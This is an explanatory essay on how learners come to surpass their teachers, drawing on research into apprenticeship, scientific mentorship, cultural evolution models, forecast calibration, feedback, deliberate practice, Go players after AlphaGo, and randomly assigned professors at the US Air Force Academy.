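Jacotot could make his piano pupils practise, but he could not show them how a good pianist plays. An apprentice spends years beside someone who can do the job, and watches the master choose what to work on, notice mistakes and fix them. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words.

### How an apprentice learns

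In the 1970s, the anthropologist Jean Lave studied apprentice tailors in Liberia. They learned the steps of garment-making in reverse order, starting with buttons and cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. An apprentice can unpick a crooked hem, but a wrong cut wastes the material. By the time the apprentices cut cloth, they had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces had to fit together.

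Lave and Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that newcomers to a trade learn by doing real work, starting with small, peripheral jobs and taking on harder ones as they improve. Apprentices also need to see the skilled part of the work. In one of the book's examples, supermarkets kept apprentice butchers at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't see others cutting the meat.

Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman asked in 1989 how schools could teach reading, writing and mathematics in a way similar to a tailor's apprenticeship. This is difficult because students can't watch a reader's thinking as they can watch a tailor's work. In their method, cognitive apprenticeship, the teacher first does the task while thinking aloud (modelling), then watches the student try it and gives hints (coaching). The teacher also does the parts that the student can't manage yet, and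 gradually stops helping.

One of their examples was a method for teaching poor readers, in which teacher and pupils take turns leading a discussion of a text. The leader asks a question about the passage, summarizes it, clears up anything confusing and predicts what comes next. At first the teacher does most of this, and by the end the pupils do. In a small pilot study, comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after about 20 sessions. Barak Rosenshine and Carla Meister reviewed 16 studies of the method in 1994 and found a typical effect of 0.88 SD on tests that the studies' researchers had designed, but 0.32 SD on standardized tests.

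Another example was Alan Schoenfeld's mathematics course, where students brought in problems he hadn't seen and watched him try to solve them. A textbook shows the solution that worked, but Schoenfeld's students also saw him start on a wrong approach, realize it and try something else. A student who learns to catch such mistakes can use that skill on problems the teacher never solved.

Learners also copy steps that do nothing. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children watched a person open a puzzle box with some unnecessary actions. When the box was transparent, so that the unnecessary actions were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, while the children mostly copied them. Copying everything is sensible for a beginner who can't tell which steps matter, but it preserves the master's bad habits.

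### Scientists who trained under prizewinners

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates for *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior colleagues. They tended to say they had learned standards and ways of working rather than facts. One, who had worked with the physicist Ernest Lawrence, said there were always people around who knew more than Lawrence did.

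These numbers can't show that the training caused the students' later success. Ambitious students sought out the best laboratories, which could choose among them, and Zuckerman's sample leaves out the many people who trained under a laureate and never won. Laureates can also nominate others for the prize, so a master could help a former student gain recognition as well as do better research.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to deal with selection by looking at mentors before they became famous. They followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with others in the same discipline who had similar records before the prize, on measures such as citations, publications, number of students and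 university rank. A student choosing between two such mentors would have had little reason to expect one of them to win a prize.

Students who graduated before their mentor's prize were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as students of the other mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. When Ma and colleagues compared matched groups and adjusted for other differences, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The adjustment may be too strong, because it holds constant how often other scientists cited the student's work, which good training should also raise.

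The two groups of students found first jobs at universities of almost the same rank. For about ten years, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against the other group's 37, and then they overtook them. If the future prizewinners had simply attracted better students, we would expect those students to have led early on. But students can know things about a laboratory that don't appear in its publication record, and those who chose the future prizewinners may have been more willing to take on slow, risky problems.

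The most successful protégés worked on different topics from their mentors and coauthored only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that these protégés had learned skills that carry over to new topics, such as choosing a problem, framing a question and responding to reviewers. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Uzzi said that it is up to the mentee to use this tacit knowledge to break new ground.

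That is a reasonable explanation, but the correlation would probably exist anyway. Someone who leaves research soon after a doctorate will have written most of their papers with their supervisor, while someone with a 40-year career will have written most of theirs with others. The most able protégés may also find it easiest to get funding and jobs to work on their own topics. An average student who left the mentor's topic might do worse.

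Learning from several mentors also seems to help. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than doctoral supervisors, and researchers did better when they combined the expertise of two mentors who worked on different things. Abreu and colleagues described a similar way to surpass a group of teachers, in which a learner combines facts that no single teacher knew in full.

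Combining distant fields is also risky. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and measured their success by how many doctoral students they later supervised. Having more than one supervisor was an advantage. Having supervisors with very different expertise made scientists more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

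### German mathematics after 1933

To separate training from selection properly, one would have to change the teachers without changing the students. Something close to this happened in Germany in April 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the expulsions to estimate how much the quality of a mathematics department affected its doctoral students.

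By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Those 41 had produced almost half of the research by all 224, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, and in 1934 the mathematician David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics there any more. Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

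Waldinger compared how students' results changed at departments that lost professors and at departments that did not. Suppose that 30% of students at a strong department publish their dissertation in a top journal, compared with 20% at a weaker one. The gap might exist only because better students prefer the strong department. Now suppose the strong department loses its best professors and its figure falls to 18%, while the weaker department keeps its professors and its figure falls to 19%. Neither this preference nor something that affected all German students that year can explain why the strong department's figure fell by 11 points more.

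The data covered all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a professor's quality by citations to papers published between 1925 and 1932, and a department's quality by the average of its professors' quality. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in a department's quality.

| Student's later career | Average for all students | Effect of one SD |
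|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Other mathematicians cited their work at least once | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the evidence that training caused them is much better than in the studies of prizewinners. Losing a supervisor halfway through a doctorate is disruptive whoever takes over, which could make teaching quality look more important than it was. But in ten departments the dismissed professors were less cited than those who stayed, so average quality rose, which helps to separate the effect of quality from that of disruption.

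The study measured the whole department rather than the student's own supervisor. A student at Göttingen in 1930 could learn from seminars and from many other professors and students. The student could also get letters of recommendation from famous people, which may explain some of the effect on careers.

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, studied supervisors in a leading physics graduate programme. They used professors' arrivals and departures to account for students and supervisors choosing each other. A supervisor one standard deviation (SD) better raised the growth in a student's research achievement by 0.54 SD. That is more than five times the effect of a teacher's subject knowledge in Peru's primary schools, though the comparison is loose because supervisors differ in more than knowledge and students work with them for years.

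Research skill may matter much less in ordinary university teaching. In *Are Professors Worth It?*, Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz studied a university that randomly assigned students to small tutorial groups. Having a professor rather than a lower-ranked instructor made no difference to students' results in that course or in later ones. Tutorials cover material from the textbook, so a professor's experience of choosing problems and abandoning bad ideas is of little use there.

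### Changing teachers as skill grows

Many musicians and athletes surpass their first teacher and then move to a better one. Benjamin Bloom's *Developing Talent in Young People* (1985) reported interviews with 120 concert pianists, sculptors, Olympic swimmers, tennis players, mathematicians and neurologists who had reached the top of their fields. Bloom's team also spoke to many of their parents and some of their teachers.

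The 21 pianists usually started with a kind local teacher who was good with children and made lessons enjoyable, but was not an exceptional musician. Some years later, they moved to a more expert and demanding teacher, who corrected details of technique and expected hours of practice a day. Finally, a master who trained professionals worked with them on interpretation and on their careers. They took about 17 years on average to get from their first lesson to international recognition.

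A pianist's first teacher doesn't need to know what the last one knows. A six-year-old has to learn to read notes and to want to come back next week, and an ordinary teacher may be better at teaching this than a famous one. The next teacher can build on it and correct bad habits, although a pianist who has held their hands wrong for five years may find that hard to unlearn.

Bloom's interviews have the same weakness as Zuckerman's. Everyone interviewed had succeeded, and they were describing their childhoods decades later. Other children must also have started with kind local teachers, moved to demanding ones and not become concert pianists. The interviews show that a pupil can reach the top after starting with a modest teacher, but not that this sequence of teachers is the best one.

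At the highest level, the pupil often performs better than the teacher. An Olympic swimming coach can't swim as fast as the swimmer, and probably never could. But the coach can watch the stroke from outside, which the swimmer can't, and knows what has worked for other people. They can then both use a stopwatch to check whether a change has helped.

### Whether the best performers teach best

Experts may have forgotten what it is like not to know their subject. Pamela Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer tested this in 2001 by having experts and beginners teach novices to wire electronic circuits. The experts' explanations were more abstract and contained fewer concrete instructions. Novices taught by beginners did better at the circuit they had been taught, but those taught by experts did better at a different one.

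So the experts passed on something useful that the first test would not have shown. A beginner might say which wire goes into which hole, and a novice needs nothing more for that circuit. An expert might explain what the connection does. That is harder to follow, but it also applies to the next circuit.

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) found that experts did not give more helpful advice than other people, in studies with 8,693 participants. In the main experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds of a game in which they had a minute to make words from a board of letters, then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and some of them read advice from one of the 100 before playing five more. The advice helped, but advice from the best players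 helped no more than advice from the others. An experiment with darts gave similar results.

The players still thought the best performers' advice had helped them more, although nobody had told them how well their adviser had played. The best performers had written more suggestions, and the players seem to have taken this as a sign of better advice. But the number of suggestions was unrelated to how much a player improved.

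Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled people may leave out the basics because they no longer think about them. They may also be poor at explaining what they do, or give more advice than anyone could use. The British Psychological Society points out that the players had little time to absorb the advice, so a long list of good suggestions might have been more useful later.

The game is also very unlike an apprenticeship. The advisers never saw the players, so they couldn't notice what a particular player was doing wrong. Sadler and Sonnert's science teachers needed to know their students' usual mistakes as well as the right answers. The players also never saw the advisers play, and if much of an expert's skill is tacit, it should help least when the teaching is written advice.

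### How a group can improve on its best member

Apprentices usually copy imperfectly, so a craft might be expected to get worse with each generation. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out a mathematical model of when it does and when it improves instead. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most end up worse than this master, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill then changes in each generation by

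$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average skill, and $\Delta \bar z$ is how much it changes. $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ is how far the most common result falls short of the master's skill, and $\beta$ is how widely the results vary. A skill that is hard to copy has a large $\alpha$, and if people make very different mistakes copying it, $\beta$ is also large.

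The logarithm comes from picking the best of many attempts. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The most common result is $\alpha$ below the master, and the best of $N$ results is on average $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$ above the most common one. The expected difference between the best apprentice and the master is therefore $\beta(0.577 + \ln N) - \alpha$, and the average skill of the group changes by the same amount.

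A single apprentice beats the master with probability $1 - \exp(-e^{-\alpha/\beta})$. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, this is about 0.7%. For $N$ apprentices, the chance that at least one beats the master is $1 - \exp(-Ne^{-\alpha/\beta})$, which gives the following results.

| Apprentices | Chance that at least one beats the master | Expected skill of the best apprentice, compared with the master |
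|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.4β lower |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.1β lower |
| 83 | 43% | equal |
| 800 | 99.5% | 2.3β higher |

With more than about 83 apprentices, the expected skill of the best one is higher than the master's. At that threshold, the chance that any apprentice beats the master in a given generation is still below half, but one who does may do so by a lot. The threshold rises quickly for skills that are harder to copy. It is about 620 apprentices if $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, and about 4,550 if $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$.

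Each learner in this model makes different random errors, and the group keeps the few that turn out to be improvements, so more variation helps. When Simon learned to sign, the random errors averaged out instead. But the learners have to be able to tell whose work is best. If they can't, and each copies someone at random, the formula applies with $N = 1$ however many people there are, and a skill that is hard to copy gets steadily worse.

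Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from at least 18,000 years ago, but none from the last 3,500 years or so. Stone tools, which are probably easier to copy, improved slightly over the same period.

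Henrich estimated that isolation left Tasmania with about 800 people who could learn a given craft from one another. By the formula, a skill for which $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$ needs about 1,700 learners to keep from declining. It would improve in a population of 4,000 and decline in one of 800, even if people in both were equally intelligent and tried equally hard. Other researchers have argued that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich replied that people in Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar climate, used bone tools, nets, bows and sewn clothing.

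### Experiments on group size and the case against the model

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game in which men in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The nets were harder to make. Players could see how well others had done and copy them. Larger groups were better at keeping both skills and more likely to improve them.

In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had chains of students learn to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Each student could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. After ten generations, the least skilled student with five teachers did better than the most skilled with one. A second experiment, on rock-climbing knots, started with trained people. Skill declined under both conditions, but less with five teachers.

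Other experiments found no benefit from learning from more people. When Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to build paper aeroplanes in 2010, those who could watch more builders did no better. Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported in 2019 that aeroplanes improved over the generations when each person saw the work of one earlier builder, but not when each saw the work of two or four. People may have had too much to take in. A simple aeroplane may also be so easy to copy that one teacher is enough.

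In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued that Henrich's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about whom people copy. In their simulations, population size made no difference when everyone learned only from a parent or when everyone copied the most common way of doing things. When people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. According to the studies of small-scale societies they cite, children learn mainly from their parents.

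In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues said that the same studies show people learning first from their parents and then from someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, also learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper included a version of the model in which learners copy the best person only a proportion $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplied the whole formula by $p$, which slowed change but left the threshold the same.

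That version is too generous, because it assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. But even if they do lose something, the master's skill survives as long as enough people copy the master. If half the population does, it needs to be roughly twice as large, about 170 people instead of 83. The objection by Vaesen and colleagues is decisive only if almost nobody learns from anyone other than their parents.

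The archaeological and ethnographic evidence is mixed. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* that the evidence doesn't support population size as the explanation for changes in early technology. But an earlier paper Collard co-wrote, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger farming and herding populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Henrich and colleagues object that a census may miss some of the people a group learns from. A small group that trades and marries with its neighbours can learn from all of them, so its effective $N$ may be much larger than its population.

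Vaesen and colleagues also object that people can improve by practising, so a group that loses its best members can compensate by spending more time learning. Henrich's formula has no separate term for practice, so its effect would appear as a smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $\beta$. This may be the most important omission for an individual apprentice. Someone who copies a master badly at 20 can still surpass the master by 40, after two decades of seeing which pots cracked in the kiln.

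## Weather forecasters, clinicians and chess players: learning from outcomes

A potter who opens the kiln sees which pots cracked, whether or not their teacher could have predicted it. People in many professions get outcome feedback like this, and some of them learn things nobody taught them.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the signs they were using. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list later became a training programme for new nurses.

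### Why experience produces skill in some jobs

Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying firefighters and other experts with good intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman had studied people, including professionals, whose intuitions were bad. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable signs of what will happen and they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

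A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to recognize the signs. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hard. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

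A person can be an expert at one task and not at another. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A psychotherapist soon learns whether a remark upset a patient, but may never learn whether the patient was well five years later. Kahneman and Klein think this makes professionals overconfident, because success at tasks with good feedback makes them trust their judgement on tasks without it.

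People can also receive feedback and remain just as confident in their judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so they did fall ill, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

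### What it means for a forecast to be calibrated

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Rain would not prove the forecast wrong, so to check it we have to look at all the days on which the forecaster said 30%. If it rained on about 30 of every 100 such days, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rained on 50 of every 100, the forecaster should have said 50%.

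Meteorologists often score such forecasts with a rule that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. The score for one day is $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of rain is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With a real chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 50% raises it to 0.25, and saying 90% raises it to 0.57. Exaggerating never pays in the long run.

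Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and also be perfectly calibrated. Their average squared error would be 0.09 instead of 0.21. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts were fairly well calibrated but weaker at telling wet days from dry ones.

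### Forecasters and doctors compared

American forecasters have included probabilities of rain in their public forecasts since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could assign these probabilities reliably. In more than 17,000 Chicago forecasts over four years, the frequency of rain stayed close to the stated probability across almost the whole scale.

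Doctors did far worse in a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. Doctors at an outpatient clinic examined about 1,500 patients with a cough and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia. When they put it at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had the disease. The doctors knew which symptoms made pneumonia more likely, but their probability estimates were much too high.

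A forecaster answers the same question every day with a probability and finds out the next day what happened. A doctor who sends a coughing patient home with antibiotics may never see the patient again, and if the patient recovers, that doesn't show whether it was pneumonia. Doctors also seldom have to give a probability for a diagnosis, and they may lean towards pneumonia on purpose, because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The forecasters also had computer models to help them, so the comparison somewhat overstates their own skill.

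Feedback is not enough to improve predictions if there are no good signs to base them on. When 56 paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chances that chest X-rays and throat cultures would come back positive, the more experienced ones predicted the X-rays better. Their predictions of throat cultures did not consistently improve with training. Paediatricians get the results of both tests, so a likely explanation is that sore throats look much the same whether bacteria or viruses cause them.

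### When feedback from other people helps

Most feedback in schools and workplaces comes from people, and it often makes performance worse. In 1996 Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effects from experiments in which someone told people how they were doing. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but 38% of the effects were negative. They found more negative effects than chance would produce if feedback always helped a little.

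Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and hurts when it directs attention to the person. A pupil who hears "you forgot to carry the one" can fix the mistake, while one who hears "you're so good at this" may start worrying about staying good. Their results fit this fairly well. Feedback improved performance by 0.55 SD when it told people how much they had changed since earlier attempts and by 0.43 SD when it gave the correct solution, but by only 0.09 SD when it included praise and 0.08 SD when it threatened people's self-esteem. Feedback meant to discourage people lowered their performance by 0.14 SD.

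Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie published a newer synthesis in 2020, covering 994 effects from 435 studies, and found that feedback improved learning by an average of 0.48 SD. The effect was 0.24 SD for simple rewards and punishments, 0.46 SD for feedback on whether an answer was right, and 0.99 SD for feedback that also covered how the student was working and what to do differently. The last figure is probably too high to expect in an ordinary classroom, but the order makes sense, because a student who is told only that an answer is wrong still has to work out why.

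Even accurate feedback can mislead if it measures a proxy, as exam scores sometimes do.

### Deliberate practice and what the teacher does

Outcomes at work often come too rarely to learn much from. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. A batter who practises with a pitcher for the same time can face several hundred, many of them aimed at that weakness.

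*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) uses the term "deliberate practice" for activities that a teacher designs to improve a student's performance and that the student works on between lessons. The teacher finds the student's errors, chooses exercises to correct them, and decides when the student is ready for something harder. The student repeats the exercise with full concentration and gets feedback on each attempt. The work is tiring and usually not much fun, and even top performers seldom manage more than about four hours a day.

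The student also has to learn to judge the results. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) explains that violinists need to hold the sound they want in mind, compare it with what they hear themselves play, and try again. At the next lesson, the teacher points out differences they missed. Once students can hear those differences, they can correct them without the teacher. But violinists who have the wrong sound in mind will practise towards it.

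Chess players can keep improving this way after they have outgrown any available teacher. Chess masters told Ericsson and colleagues that they spent about four hours a day on published games between top players. They look at a position, choose a move, and check it against the move played in the game. If the moves differ, they try to find out why. A player with a good library can learn from hundreds of stronger players without meeting any of them. Bobby Fischer, who became a grandmaster at 15, eventually owned about 400 chess books.

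This method stops working for someone who already plays better than the people in the books. Ericsson and colleagues say that the most eminent performers go beyond what their teachers know and contribute something new, which nobody could have taught them directly. Their evidence for how this happens is mostly biographical. For instance, famous scientists and authors tended to write for a few hours every morning, but many less successful people must have done the same.

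### How much practice explains

Ericsson and colleagues tested their theory at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors named the violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers compared them with ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. The three groups had the same mix of men and women and were similar in age. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week.

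In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists in each group. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were groups. The table shows the average number of hours students had practiced alone by age 18.

| Group | Berlin | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
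| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In both cities, the least accomplished group had practised much less than the others. But in Cleveland the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, and most of the best had practised less than the good group's average. Practice explained 26% of the variation in skill in Cleveland, compared with 48% in Berlin. Knowing the purpose of the study may have influenced the answers in Berlin. The Cleveland students may also have been better violinists overall, since they had entered many more competitions, and practice might matter less at that level. Both studies were small.

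Macnamara and Maitra also asked how much of the practice a teacher had designed. Those hours explained 23% of the variation, no more than all the hours spent practising alone, so there was no sign that teachers' exercises worked better than the students' own. But these students had taken lessons since childhood, and probably got many of the ideas for their own exercises from their teachers.

The largest test, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), combined 88 studies. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives corrected figures. Deliberate practice explained 14% of the variation in performance overall, meaning that predicting people's performance from their practice would produce squared errors 14% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. It explained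 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions.

The low figure for professions roughly fits Kahneman and Klein's argument, though performance is also harder to measure in a profession than in a race. The 2014 analysis found a similar pattern when it sorted activities by predictability. Practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

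Ericsson replied that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice, because they counted activities that no teacher had designed or supervised. Ericsson and Harwell removed the studies that didn't meet their criteria and found that practice explained 29% of the variation in performance in the rest, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. The correction would be that large if the measures of practice and performance each had a reliability of about 0.69. If both had a reliability of 0.80, the figure Hambrick and colleagues had assumed for practice, 29% would rise only to 45%.

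Hambrick and colleagues answered that Ericsson had changed the definition. In an earlier reply he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice and some of his own. They seem right that the definition shifted. But Ericsson was also right that an hour of tennis with friends differs from an hour of work on a weak backhand, and counting hours does not distinguish them.

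People differ greatly in how much practice they need. In a study of chess players in Buenos Aires, those who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. All of this research compares students with one another, not with their teachers, so it doesn't show how much practice it takes to surpass a teacher.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players already practised hard, learned from strong teachers and studied thousands of recorded games. They also had outcome feedback, but a game can last 200 moves or more and has only one result. A player can't easily tell which moves caused a loss. If all the experts considered an opening bad, few people played it, so players had little chance to find out that it was good.

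In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Over the next few years, programs of similar strength became publicly available. They estimate the chance of winning after every move, so a player can see which moves lowered it.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program much stronger than any human to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than new moves had been before.

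Some of this improvement could come from memorization. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied the period around the release of one such program and found that players improved most early in the game, when moves are easiest to prepare in advance, and that their moves came to match the program's suggestions more closely. But nobody can memorize a reply to every position, and the rise in new moves suggests that players also gave up some mistaken ideas about what was worth trying. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, a rise that began when the programs appeared, after decades with little change, is hard to explain without them.

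These players surpassed their human teachers, but not the programs. Like AlphaGo, language models now learn from outcomes when developers train them on problems with checkable answers.

### Why a weaker player can coach a stronger one

A coach who plays worse than the player can't supply better moves the way a Go program can, but may still recognize a good one. Kahneman and Klein describe a word puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" is right. They also say that Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, although weaker players could follow the idea once led through it.

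A coach can also find mistakes by keeping records. Suppose a chess player loses 40 games in a year, and the coach notices that in 15 of them the player had a good position but ran short of time. Even a coach who couldn't have won those games can see the problem. The player might miss it, because each loss seemed to have its own cause. The coach can set exercises with a strict time limit and count these losses again the next year.

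This works less well when the mistake is in the moves themselves and too subtle for the coach to notice. The coach then has to rely on stronger players, a chess program or the results of games. A coach with a firm but mistaken idea of good style could also persuade a player to give up a habit that wins games.

There is little direct evidence on coaches who are weaker players than their students. The best-known example is Judit Polgár, who became a grandmaster at 15. Her father, a teacher and only an amateur player, coached her from the age of four or five. But she also had two sisters who became very strong players, and she later had stronger coaches. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study in which chess players with coaches had higher ratings, but they also studied alone more, and coaching had no separate benefit.

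There is better evidence that coaching can help people who are already qualified. In 2018, Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan combined 60 studies of coaching for schoolteachers. Coaching improved the teachers' teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and their pupils' test scores by 0.18. The analysis didn't separate coaches who taught better than the teachers they coached from those who taught worse.

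Research on professional basketball suggests that a coach's own skill does matter. Amanda Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald found in 2011 that NBA teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players. Most of those coaches could no longer have kept up with their players, so the teams must have benefited from something the coaches remembered or understood, or perhaps from the respect their playing careers had earned them. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would assign equally strong players at random to coaches of different playing strength.

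## The US Air Force Academy: higher exam scores now, weaker results later

The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random. Carrell and West (2010) used this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* to test whether the professors whose students scored highest in a course also prepared them best for later courses.

They studied 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, and concentrated on introductory calculus. Every calculus class followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. Each professor marked every student's answer to a particular question, so professors couldn't do much to help their own classes by marking generously. Afterwards the students had to take further courses that required calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, and they couldn't choose their professors for those either.

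### Effects on the exam and on later courses

Because students are randomly assigned, classes start out about equally able. If one professor's students consistently do better, the professor is probably the reason. Carrell and West compared professors this way on calculus scores and again on results in the later courses.

Let $a$ be a professor's effect on calculus scores and $b$ the same professor's effect on later results. Then

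$$b = \rho a + \phi,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the calculus gain that carries over, and $\phi$ is anything useful the professor taught that the calculus exams did not measure. Carrell and West estimated $\rho$ by dividing the covariance of $a$ and $b$ (how far they rise and fall together) by the variance of $a$:

$$\rho = \frac{-0.0004}{0.0028} \approx -0.14.$$

On this estimate, none of the gain carried over. In school mathematics, by comparison, between a fifth and a half of a teacher's effect on test scores remained a year later, according to studies that Carrell and West cite.

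A professor one standard deviation (SD) better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by 0.05 SD. The effect on calculus scores was about the same size, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. But the professors who were good at raising calculus scores were generally not the ones who were good at preparing students for later courses.

Carrell and West go further and say that professors who raise calculus scores harm their students' later results. The estimate of $\rho$ is too imprecise to show this, because it is not statistically different from zero.

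The results on experience are clearer. Professors who had taught for more than three years were 0.79 SD worse than newer ones at raising calculus scores, but 0.66 SD better at raising later results. These are standard deviations of the professors' effects, so the differences in students' scores were at most about 0.04 SD.

Students preferred the professors who raised their calculus scores. Carrell and West examined six questions from the student evaluations. On every question, even the one about how much students had learned, the students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus and worse in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus scores.

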